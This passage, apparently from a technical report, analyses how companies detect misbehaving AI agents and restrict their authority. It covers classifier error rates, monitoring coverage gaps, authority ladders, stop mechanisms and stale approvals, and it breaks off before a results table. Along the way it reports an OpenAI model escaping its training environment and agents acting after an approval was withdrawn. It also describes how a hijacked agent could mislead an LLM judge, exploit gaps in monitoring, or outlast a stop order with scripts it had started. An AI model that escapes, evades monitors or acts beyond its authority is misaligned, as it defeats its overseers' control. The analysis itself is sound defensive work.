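Suppose a needless pause costs $200 and a missed incident costs $200,000. The threshold is 200 / 200,200, or about 0.1%. A precision of 0.9% is well above that, so the company should pause the agent when the alarm sounds, even though more than 99% of the pauses will be needless. In the example, the needless pauses cost about $20,000 a day, but the company avoids an average of $190,000 a day in losses.

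Suppose the same alarm would give the agent emergency power to change firewall rules. A wrongful grant costs $200,000, perhaps because an attacker controls the agent, and withholding the power in a real emergency costs $20,000. The threshold becomes 200,000 / 220,000, or about 91%. To reach it with the same detection rate and base rate, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 105,000 harmless sessions. It would probably be easier to reach it with independent evidence, such as the bank's records in the payment service case.

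The pause calculation assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss, but C_omit should include only the damage that acting would still prevent. If the alarm comes after 90% of the damage is done, a pause saves $20,000 and the threshold rises to about 1%. Pausing at a precision of 0.9% would then cost slightly more than it saved. Automatic pausing can therefore be a bad policy with a slower detector, even if that detector makes no more mistakes.

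The company also needs a reasonable estimate of the base rate. If a crisis happened once every 100 days instead of every day, the alarm's precision would be about 0.01%. The company would still spend $20,000 a day on needless pauses but avoid only $1,900 a day in losses. With these costs, pausing on every alarm breaks even at one crisis every nine or ten days.

The formula also assumes that a justified pause costs nothing and that every mistake of a given type costs the same. The hundredth needless pause of the day may cost more than the first if it leads the engineers to switch the detector off. A company that couldn't survive a $200,000 loss would also have reason to act on weaker evidence than the average costs would justify.

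### Measured error rates of permission classifiers

The detection rate of 95% and the false-positive rate of 1% are invented for illustration. Some of the most detailed figures for a deployed system concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a language-model classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It judges individual actions and doesn't declare a crisis, but it too can miss real problems and raise false alarms.

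Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for the two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of tool calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

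Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and the 17% miss rate on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the 17% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

Anthropic doesn't report how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary use, so the share of blocks that are justified is unknown. If one tool call in 1,000 were dangerous, the 0.4% false-positive rate and 17% false-negative rate would imply that about 17% of blocks were justified. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% would be. Even this might be acceptable, because the agent can usually just retry after a needless block. The classifier returns its reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

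Independent researchers got much worse results on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's intention was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Of the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Because it blocked safe actions slightly more often than dangerous ones, a block on these tasks gave no evidence of danger.

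Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the type of task and don't see a contradiction. Anthropic's analysis supports this. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly labeled the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

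Anthropic published further tests in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, the kind of decline Axelsson feared. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

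Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement gives no new false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether the classifier improved or mainly became stricter.

| Test data for auto mode | False-positive rate | Share missed | Source |
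|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| 52 real overeager actions | Not measured | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Not measured | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 160 checked actions from ambiguous tasks | 31.9% | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Not measured | 11% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | Not reported | 7% | Anthropic |

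Sometimes the classifier's input doesn't contain the information it needs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A classifier that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart. TS-Guard, one such classifier, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins. Another, Qwen3Guard, blocked nothing, so it had no false positives but missed every dangerous task.

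Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code with auto mode's rules, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier. In that setup, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 3.9% of the twins. These figures are evidence about auto mode's design, and the results might differ with Anthropic's own model.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container. It records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts, then gives a summary to a language model that decides whether to keep or undo the result. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only one of the 102 twins. Without the summary, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. The benchmark didn't include attackers who adapt to Caper, for instance by writing a tool that behaves well until it leaves the container.

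Better information made a large difference, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem. Half the tasks in this benchmark are dangerous. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, Caper's measured rates would give a precision of about 0.8%, close to that of the invented detector.

### Repeated checks

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

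1 − (1 − F)^n

Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so a harmless session with 100 checked calls has a 33% chance of at least one false block. If every block ended the session, long harmless tasks would often fail. To keep the chance of a false block at 1% for the whole session, the false-block rate per call would have to be about 0.01%.

False blocks make session figures hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce the same figure in harmless sessions with about 26 checked calls each. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

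Repeated checks can also help detect a crisis that lasts. A detector with a 50% chance of detecting a data leak at each check would detect it within five checks 97% of the time, again if the checks are independent. Repetition doesn't help with a command that deletes a database, because there is only one chance to detect it.

Auto mode calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks were independent, any given three consecutive calls would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million times. The real frequency is probably much higher, because a classifier that wrongly blocks an action is likely to make the same mistake when the agent tries again.

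### Detectors that fail together

Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the company adds a second detector that also catches 95% of crises and flags 1% of harmless sessions. If the detectors' errors are independent, both will flag 90% of crises but only 0.01% of harmless sessions, which raises precision from 0.9% to 47%.

Most of that gain disappears if the same harmless events set off both detectors. A night of security patches could trigger both a limit on restarts and a CUSUM test on tool calls, because each restart is a tool call. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, requiring both to fire gives a precision of only about 1.8%.

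Detectors can also miss the same crises. When Naagarajan and Streif compared an internal detector with a text detector, 36 of 144 failed runs went undetected by both. If the misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed about 24 of the runs, so the second detector was less useful as a backup than its own detection rate suggested.

Two detectors are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. The two stages of auto mode receive the same user messages and tool calls, so neither can notice something that appears only in a tool's result. A check based on a network log or a bank's records would be more independent, but it could still fail at the same time as the detector it was checking if, for example, both depended on the same broken clock.

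### Coverage

A detector can't catch a crisis in activity that it doesn't examine. If crises are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, then:

overall detection rate = share of activity monitored × detection rate within that share

A company that monitors 80% of its sessions and detects 95% of the crises in them catches 76% of all crises. Improving the detector can't raise that share above 80%. Monitoring every session would raise it to 95% and add about 20 false alarms a day in the example with 10,000 sessions. If the unmonitored sessions are riskier than average, the share the company catches now is below 76%.

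Monitoring coverage is often incomplete, even at companies that develop advanced AI. CNA reported in October 2026 that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents whose models match or exceed GPT-5.5.

A system may also leave some actions unchecked by design. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without consulting the classifier. This saves time, and developers can review the edits later through version control. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. Counting them raised the share of dangerous actions that auto mode missed from 70.3% to 81.0%.

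## Authority levels and the rules for moving between them

A company can act on a doubtful alarm more readily if the response is mild. Shutting the server agent down for the night is expensive if the alarm is false, while making it ask before each restart takes a few minutes of the on-duty engineer's time. To respond mildly, the company needs levels of authority between full and none, and rules for moving the agent from one level to another.

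### What a trigger can change

The simplest partial response is to withdraw a tool, such as the restart command. A trigger can also leave the tool in place but restrict the resources it works on, so that the agent may still restart test machines but not the payment service. Or it can reduce how much the agent may do, for example to five restarts an hour or $50 a day of newly rented machines. Shajari's trading agent has several such caps, including limits on order value, number of orders and daily loss.

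Network access should be controlled separately from other permissions. An agent that can read logs and reach any internet address can send out passwords it finds in those logs. Without outside connections, it can still work out why a service failed.

On Shajari's five-step autonomy scale, an agent observes, makes recommendations, acts after a person approves, acts alone within limits, or, at the top step, acts alone and delegates work to other agents. If a trigger restricts the server agent but not the helper agents it has already started, the helpers may keep restarting machines.

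Approval requirements also come in grades. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for AI agents in financial institutions, lists five. Under the strictest, a person must approve every action. Under the next, an action goes ahead after a set time unless somebody intervenes. If the engineer is asleep, the strictest grade stops the agent, while the next lets every action go ahead after the set time.

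A trigger can also restrict the agent to working on a simulated copy of the system. The company then sees what the agent would have done, which is useful when it suspects that the problem lies with the agent rather than its environment.

Individual requests may still need their own checks. In one of Shajari's examples, an agent is allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order has to wait because it lacks clearance from the compliance department. The agent's authority hasn't changed, and its other orders can proceed.

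### A ladder for the server agent

A company can bundle these settings into a few levels. Here is a possible ladder for the server agent:

| Level | What the agent may do | Outside network | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read logs | None | None |
| Supervised | Also restart a hung service | None | An engineer approves each restart |
| Normal | The same actions | A list of approved addresses | None |
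| Emergency | Also change firewall rules and restore a database, on machines named in the incident | The same list | An engineer approves the move to this level, which lasts an hour |

Each level permits everything that the level below it permits. No level lets the agent delete backups, because that is above its ceiling.

The restart alarm might move the agent from Normal to Supervised, while the use of a decoy password would move it straight to Read-only. The cost comparison that set the threshold for a pause applies to each move separately, so a small step down can rest on weaker evidence than a large one. But the size of a step depends on whether an engineer is available. If no engineer answers at 3 a.m., the agent can do no more in Supervised than in Read-only, and the company should assign a false alarm the same cost in either case.

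### Why authority is only partly ordered

The ladder works because its four settings nest inside one another, but many settings don't. For example, one setting might let the agent restart services but cut its outside network access, while another keeps the network access but forbids restarts. Neither gives the agent strictly less authority than the other. The first protects better against data theft, and the second against an agent that keeps restarting the payment service.

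Shajari defines the relation by comparing every dimension. State A is at or below state B, written A ⪯ B, if A is no more permissive than B in any respect. It follows that every request q that A permits, B permits too:

{q : A permits q} ⊆ {q : B permits q}

The authority states are partially ordered, meaning that some pairs have no ranking. A single "trust score" from 0 to 100 would rank every pair, so evidence that an agent restarts servers reliably would also count as evidence that it handles passwords safely.

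The lack of a ranking matters when two alarms sound together. Suppose the response to a restart alarm is to cap restarts at five an hour, and the response to a data alarm is to cut the outside network. The company can permit only the requests that both responses permit, which means five restarts an hour and no outside network, without deciding which alarm is more serious. On the ladder, the nearest level that satisfies both alarms is Supervised, which also adds an approval that neither response includes.

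In return, a single ladder of authority levels is much easier to test than separate settings for each dimension. Seven dimensions with three settings each would give 2,187 combinations, and an engineer woken at night would have to understand the one in force. A sensible compromise is a short ladder for most alarms, with a separate switch for network access.

### From evidence to authority

A ladder specifies the available levels but not which one the agent deserves now. Shajari's model derives that from evidence about the agent, such as test results. Each piece of evidence has to pass two checks. It must be valid, meaning authentic and still in date, and it must apply to present conditions. If E is all the evidence at hand and X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the usable evidence E* is:

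E* = {e in E : e is valid, and e applies to X}

Usable evidence supports claims, such as "the trading strategy is sound" or "the price data are reliable". A policy then maps the supported claims C to an effective authority:

A_now = F(A_max, X, E*, C, P), with A_now ⪯ A_max

Here A_max is the ceiling and P is the policy. The function F also takes the current state X directly, so some rules can apply regardless of the evidence. For example, if the exchange halts trading, the agent loses the right to place orders, however good its test results are.

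In Shajari's sample configuration, one test result applies only while the market is normal or moderately disturbed, the price data are at most 30 seconds old, and the agent runs the model version that was tested. The result supports two claims, about the model and the strategy. These and seven other claims make up a composite claim that autonomous trading is safe. When the market leaves the tested range, the result no longer applies, the two claims lose their support, and the composite claim fails. The policy then reduces the agent's authority.

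Requiring all nine claims is cautious, but each claim adds its own chance of a false alarm. If each one wrongly lost its support 1% of the time, independently of the others, the composite claim would wrongly fail about 8.6% of the time.

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence is useful when an agent changes itself. Suppose the trading agent learns a new method of executing orders from its own practice runs. Its old evaluation is still valid for the old agent, but it may not apply to the new one. Under Shajari's model, having the same identity and passwords doesn't entitle the agent to keep its authority after the change. It might keep the right to analyze securities but need approval for live orders until somebody tests the new method.

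Shajari tested the model on a simulated trading agent. In the normal market, the agent could trade live on its own, with orders of up to $10,000, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the test switched the market to an unfamiliar state, the agent could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, subject to human approval. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. As a control, the test also changed a dashboard's color theme, which did not affect the agent's authority.

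Another test applied two policies to the same evidence after a market change. The cautious policy restricted the agent to $1,000 proposals, while the tolerant one let it keep trading live on its own, with a $5,000 limit. Someone still has to make the hard judgment about how much risk to accept, but the model puts that judgment in a written policy that people can inspect.

These results show that the program works as designed. Shajari wrote the model, the code and the scenarios, and the tests fed each change of conditions directly to the program, so they don't measure how often a monitor would miss a market change or how late it would report one. The tests cover an agent losing authority and getting it back, but not earning more than it started with.

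Shajari also didn't compare his system with a simpler method. A single handwritten rule, "if the market is abnormal, allow only small proposals", would have produced the same contraction. The argument for tracing evidence is that nobody can write such a rule for every dependency in advance, but someone has to declare the dependencies in Shajari's system too, and he acknowledges that he hasn't shown it takes less work to maintain. The model may also rely on evidence that is valid and applicable but misleading, since an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test.

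### Flagging first and quarantining later

Narayanan and Nagaraj split the response to an alarm into a cheap stage and an expensive one. Their detector looks for drift in an agent's written reasoning. It converts the text of each run into a list of numbers and averages the lists from a set of approved runs to get a baseline g. It then compares g with p, the average of the most recent runs:

D = 1 − (g·p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

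The drift score D is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. If D exceeds a threshold δ but is at most 1.5δ, the agent goes under review and keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If D exceeds 1.5δ, or if a review flag remains active beyond a set number of days, the agent goes into quarantine and has to pass its full set of tests again.

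Quarantine is disruptive because it also blocks every agent that relies on the quarantined one, directly or through others. In the simulated inventory of 17 agents, the failure of one agent blocked six more. If a single threshold triggered both alerts and quarantine, setting it low enough to catch drift early would often take several healthy agents offline, and setting it high enough to avoid that would delay alerts about real drift.

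The threshold δ comes from a false-positive budget, the share of ordinary monitoring periods that the company is willing to flag. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest 5% for the riskiest agents, 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the least risky. A bank with 100 agents in the riskiest tier, each checked once a day, would therefore expect about five needless reviews a day, and quarantines should be much rarer.

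A budget is only as good as the statistics behind it. To set δ, one has to know how much D varies when nothing has changed. A common shortcut is to split the approved runs into two halves and compare them. With 500 approved runs, that compares two averages of 250 runs each. In operation, however, the detector compares a baseline of 500 runs with a window of only 100, and an average of 100 runs is much noisier. The noise in a comparison is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size:

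- two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- in operation: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

Ordinary drift scores are therefore about 50% higher in operation than in the calibration. In the simulation, each score combines the noise in 128 numbers, so it usually stays close to its average, and a 50% rise in that average pushes most harmless scores over the threshold. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that the shortcut flagged unchanged top-tier agents roughly 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Their remedy is to calibrate with the sample sizes that the detector will use, by repeatedly drawing one sample of 500 runs and another of 100 from the approved set and comparing the two.

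This mistake would be easy to overlook, because the detector would also flag every agent that had really drifted. With two stages, most of the false alarms would at first lead only to reviews. But a healthy agent could stay over the threshold indefinitely, and unless somebody cleared the flag, the review would become a quarantine when the time limit expired.

In the simulation with the matched calibration, no unchanged agent was flagged and every agent with drift went straight to quarantine. The researchers had created that drift themselves, so the result is weak evidence about subtle drift in a working system. They also caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

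The timing would have to change for the server agent. A review lasting days may suit slow drift in how an agent assesses loans, but a hijacked server agent that kept its full authority during the review could do all its damage in the first hour. A better first stage would be to move the server agent to Supervised while the engineer looks at the logs.

### A judge that scores risk and its own uncertainty

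Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, give more of the decision to a language model. (TBAC is task-based access control, which grants permissions for one task and only while it lasts.) The agent describes a task for which no rule exists. The judge, a language model, writes a list of the permissions that the task needs, scores its risk, and estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk score R is normally that of the riskiest tool on the list, taken from a table that the company maintains. If v is the uncertainty, the system calls a person when:

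R > 8.0 or v > 0.6

Otherwise it grants the permissions automatically. The two limits are the ones in the paper's examples.

In its incident-response case, a security agent plans to isolate a compromised database, copy its outgoing traffic to a safe environment for analysis, and build a replacement from the latest backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and restoring the backup has a score of 7.0, so the task gets the higher score, 9.5. The judge puts its uncertainty at 0.75 because the situation is new and complicated. An analyst reads the plan and approves it once, and the agent gets a pass that expires after 10 minutes.

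The uncertainty estimate made no difference here, because a risk of 9.5 would have sent the request to the analyst even with no uncertainty. The estimate does matter if the agent asks only to restore the backup. The risk is then 7.0, below the limit, so the uncertainty score alone determines whether a person looks at the request. If the judge's uncertainty score is 0.3, the agent is allowed to overwrite a production database on its own.

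The judge's uncertainty score can serve this purpose only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the plans it rates at 0.3 turn out to be wrong. Checking this takes many plans with known outcomes. Even with 100 plans rated at 0.3, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A company may wait years for 100 real emergencies, and good calibration on routine requests doesn't guarantee good calibration in a crisis. Fleming and colleagues report no experiment and leave calibration to future work.

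They suggest running the judge several times, or using several different judges, and measuring uncertainty by how much the answers disagree. This is probably better than asking a model to rate its own confidence, but it detects only mistakes that vary from one run or judge to the next. If an intruder has corrupted the latest backup and nothing in the request reveals it, five judges may all approve the restoration, and the measured uncertainty will be low.

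The one judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested is a discouraging precedent, because its stated probabilities were no better than chance at picking out failed runs. The judge could also be manipulated, because it reads a task description that the agent writes. A hijacked agent can describe a dangerous plan as routine, and Fleming and colleagues list defenses against this among the open problems.

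A company can still treat a high uncertainty estimate as a good reason to call a person, but a low estimate shouldn't remove a check that the action would otherwise need. In the example, the company could lower the risk limit to 6.0, so that every restoration goes to an engineer. It would then rely on the judge's uncertainty only in cases where it can tolerate a confident mistake.

Two other features need care in a crisis. The system scores a task's risk by its riskiest tool, so restoring twenty databases scores 7.0, the same as restoring one. To save time, the system may also store the judge's approval of a task and reuse it for identical requests. In Shajari's terms, an approval given before an attack may still be valid during it but no longer apply.

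### Hysteresis, dwell times and expiry

A rule with a single threshold can make an agent switch back and forth between levels. Suppose a detector gives the server agent a score from 0 to 100 every ten minutes, and the agent drops from Normal to Supervised at 70 or above. A single-threshold rule returns it to Normal as soon as the score is below 70. A more careful rule uses hysteresis, which returns the agent to Normal only when the score is below 40, and a minimum dwell time, which keeps it at Supervised for at least 60 minutes.

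| Time | Score | Simple rule | Hysteresis and dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 45 | Normal | Normal |
| 2:10 | 72 | Supervised | Supervised |
| 2:20 | 66 | Normal | Supervised |
| 2:30 | 71 | Supervised | Supervised |
| 2:40 | 38 | Normal | Supervised |
| 2:50 | 44 | Normal | Supervised |
| 3:00 | 37 | Normal | Supervised |
| 3:10 | 34 | Normal | Normal |

The simple rule changes the agent's level four times in half an hour. In a system like Shajari's, every change also cancels the approvals issued before it, so legitimate work has to start again. The careful rule changes the level twice. Hysteresis alone would have restored the agent's authority at 2:40, when the score first fell below 40. The dwell time delays this until 3:10, which gives the engineer time to read the logs. If the alarm at 2:10 was false, the agent will have spent an hour asking for approval unnecessarily.

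An emergency grant needs a maximum length. Suppose the cloud provider loses a data center at 3:20, and the engineer raises the agent to Emergency for 60 minutes so that it can restore the payment database elsewhere. At 4:20 the agent drops back to Normal, even if the engineer has forgotten the grant and the detector has stopped working. A restriction needs a minimum length instead, and it shouldn't end merely because time has passed, since an intruder could wait it out.

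The dwell time should delay only moves to a higher authority level. If the score had jumped to 95 at 2:20, or someone had used a decoy password, the agent should have gone to Read-only at once. Shajari similarly says that hysteresis must not delay the response to a confirmed, critical integrity failure. He also wants the record of past levels kept where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise a hijacked agent could falsely claim that the hour had passed.

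The rule for restoring the agent's authority can't rely on the number of completed restarts, because the restriction itself lowers that number. At the Supervised level, the agent still requests restarts, and the engineer can see whether the requests have become sensible. The rule can instead use a detector that counts requests, including refused ones.

### Moving down without approval

In all these schemes, an agent loses authority more easily than it gains it. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, state this as a rule. In their system, an agent turns tasks it performs often into fixed scripts, which then compete with its slower, step-by-step reasoning. A person has to authorize each promotion of a script. Withdrawing a script, a move "in the direction of less autonomy", requires no authorization, and a drift detector or a failed check can trigger it automatically.

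The argument for requiring approval only to raise an agent's authority is strong when lowering it by mistake does little harm. If lowering it also required approval, the agent would keep its authority during a real crisis until someone responded, and the approver would become a point of failure. When only increases need approval, an unanswered request leaves the agent with less authority.

Weber and Taneja's system can move down with little harm because the slower method is always running and handles every case the scripts don't cover. Before promoting a script, the system also checks that the method that would take over still works. If it withdraws a script by mistake, it only uses some extra computing. The server agent may have no comparable fallback. If the company drops it to Supervised at 3 a.m. and the engineer's phone is off, hung services stay hung. The rule is safe only if somebody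 has tested the lower level with the people who will be on duty. It also needs an instruction for work in progress, because an agent that loses its permission halfway through restoring a database may leave the database unusable.

The rule also depends on a clear meaning of "less", which a partial order doesn't always provide. Suppose an automatic response takes away the agent's restart permission and, to compensate, lets it redirect traffic to another data center. Although a designer might call this mode safer, it allows requests that the agent could not make before, so an attacker who controls the agent gains a new power without anyone's approval. Shajari's condition for promotion handles this case by requiring any change that permits even one new request to meet the standard for an expansion, whatever it takes away. He notes that an earlier scheme, Zhang and Zhang's Earned Authority, likewise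 allows authority to contract freely and requires evidence for both expansions and sideways moves.

What counts as approval also varies. In Shajari's market test, the agent regained its authority automatically under a policy written beforehand. Narayanan and Nagaraj require a quarantined agent to pass its tests again. Weber and Taneja want a person to decide on each promotion. This last rule is the strictest, and it can create a backlog. If 100 false alarms a day each lowered a different agent's authority and the engineers could review only 20, 80 agents would still be restricted that evening, and the engineers would be tempted to approve them without review.

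Weber and Taneja anticipate this carelessness and propose monitoring reviewers. Their system would track how long each decision takes, how often reviewers open the evidence, and how often they say no. If approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence, and a whole quarter passes without a rejection, the system would stop admitting new scripts unattended.

For the server agent, the company could treat the two upward moves differently. A return from Supervised to Normal restores only the powers the agent had before the alarm, so a written rule like the one in the table might be enough after a weak alarm, while a serious one could require human sign-off. A move from Normal to Emergency gives the agent powers it doesn't usually have, and a drop in a detector's score can't show that it needs them.

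## Making a change of authority take effect in time

Dropping the server agent to Read-only prevents only what the agent would have done afterward. How much it does before then depends on three delays. The detection delay runs from the first harmful action to the alarm. The decision delay runs from the alarm to the order to restrict the agent, and the enforcement delay runs from that order until the agent's requests start to fail. If the agent makes r calls a minute, the number that get through is:

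n = r × (T_detect + T_decide + T_enforce)

These delays can differ greatly. When one of OpenAI's models escaped its training environment in September, the alert came about 12 minutes after the relevant request, according to the technology news site CIOL. A reviewer acknowledged the alert promptly, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after it. OpenAI attributed this to confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically.

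In November, OpenAI introduced a system that carries out a stop order within 35 seconds. With these timings, and at its usual 20 calls a minute, the server agent would make this many calls:

| Delay | Length | Calls by the server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 minutes | 240 |
| Decision | 150 minutes | 3,000 |
| Enforcement | 35 seconds | About 12 |

Eliminating the enforcement delay would prevent 12 calls. Deciding within three minutes of the alert would prevent 2,940.

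Calls differ greatly in the damage they do. If a hijacked agent restarts the payment service every two minutes, there is only about a 29% chance that it will do so during the 35 seconds. If it is copying customer records, it could send out thousands of them in one call. Overwriting a backup also takes one call, and the backup is gone before any detector can respond, so the company needs to check actions like that before they run.

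If the server agent has started ten helpers that work as fast as it does, the eleven agents together make about 128 calls in 35 seconds, and the order has to reach all of them.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes the system with the 35-second limit. Control Room tracks the work that models do across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop any of it.

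When a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives a unique identifier. If the job involves an agent, OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room an order with the job's identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines reject its later requests. One order covers every model and engine that the job uses.

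The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because of a cache. Checking every request with a central service would put a heavy load on it, so the system stores recent answers and reuses them for a short time. An engine can therefore act on a stored "yes" after somebody has ordered the job to stop. If each stored answer lasted 35 seconds and orders arrived at random moments, the average delay would be about 17 seconds. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

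Control Room is fail-closed, so an engine that can't obtain authorization refuses the request. This prevents an intruder from keeping a job running by disabling Control Room, but it also means that a fault in one central service can halt legitimate research. OpenAI can probably tolerate this in a laboratory, where an interruption mostly wastes time and computing power. The same design would be harder to justify for an agent that keeps a payment service running.

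*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains why OpenAI put the check at the inference engine. Many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, which makes it a poor place for a critical safety mechanism. The engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. Because the check runs at the engine, a job loses access to the model even if its own shutdown code has a bug.

But the job itself may keep running. An agent without model output can't choose a new action, but programs it has already started may not need the model. Suppose the server agent has written a script that restarts the payment service every two minutes. Stopping the agent at the inference engine would leave that script running, so the company would also have to end the process or revoke the password it uses.

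The protection also depends on every request going through an engine that performs the check. OpenAI continuously searches for unauthorized engines that could bypass the check, but CIOL notes that the company has published no independent assessment showing that it has blocked every way around it. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself, and the company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were due to false alarms.

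It is unclear whether Control Room would have shortened the September incident much. A monitor can now order a stop without waiting for a person, which removes the decision delay if OpenAI has already decided which alerts should trigger a stop. If staff still don't know who should act on an alert, a faster stop mechanism saves very little time.

### Orders approved before the restriction

Cutting off the model doesn't recall an action that has already left the agent. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue. Before a worker (the program that submits queued orders) reaches it, new evidence about the market reduces the agent's trading limit. A worker that treats everything in the queue as approved will submit the order anyway.

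His remedy is to number each state of the agent's authority. The number, which he calls an epoch, increases by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes. The queued order carries the epoch in which it was approved, 41. Reducing the trading limit raises the current epoch to 42. When the worker tries to submit the order, the enforcement point compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ. The order can go ahead only after a complete new authorization under epoch 42.

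The number increases whether authority contracts or expands, so a higher number doesn't mean more authority. If the system reassesses the evidence and arrives at the same authority, the number stays the same and queued orders remain usable. Nobody edited a policy in this example, so a system that cancels old approvals only when someone edits a policy or a permission would have let the order through.

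Some approvals depend on facts that don't affect the agent's general authority, such as the compliance department's clearance for one order. If the department withdraws that clearance, the epoch stays at 42. Shajari's design therefore has an optional second version number for the facts behind individual actions.

Such failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In five, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed. For example, the agent program OpenClaw could run a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy, or a script that someone had rewritten after a user approved it.

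In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. A user might approve a command in one directory, and OpenClaw would also run it in another. An epoch check can't catch this, because the approval is current. The enforcement point also has to compare the action in detail with what the person approved.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that a service require a complete justification at the moment it makes a change permanent. The approval must still be in force, the facts behind it must still hold, and any earlier steps it depends on must be finished. The action must be exactly the one approved, and the branch of work it belongs to must not have been canceled.

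All these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still in force. A system that checks separately whether an approval is in force and whether version 8 is current will let the agent change the ticket, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

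Checking the authority and making the change also have to happen in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate ticket service. Two designs reread the approval just before writing to the ticket. They stopped every change whose approval the owner had already revoked, but when the owner revoked it after that last read, the unauthorized change went through every time.

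Version numbers can cause needless refusals if they cover too much. In the same research, a service with a single counter for everything refused nine harmless changes because something unrelated had changed in the meantime. When each approval referred only to the facts relevant to its own action, all nine went through. Shajari's epoch has a similar drawback, since even a small order well within the new trading limit needs a new authorization.

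### How agents respond when an approval disappears

An agent that noticed it had lost an approval could stop by itself, leaving fewer unauthorized actions for the enforcement point to block. Santos-Grueiro tested how often agents do this, using five language models that each worked on 18 tasks involving lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

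In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, it received a factual message about the change along with the result of its preparatory step. In the status condition, it received no message but had a tool for checking the current state. The services in this part of the experiment did not enforce the rule, so the outcome depended on the agent.

Each cell in the table has three numbers. They are the runs in which the agent acted without authority, the runs in which it finished the task with authority, and the runs in which it did neither:

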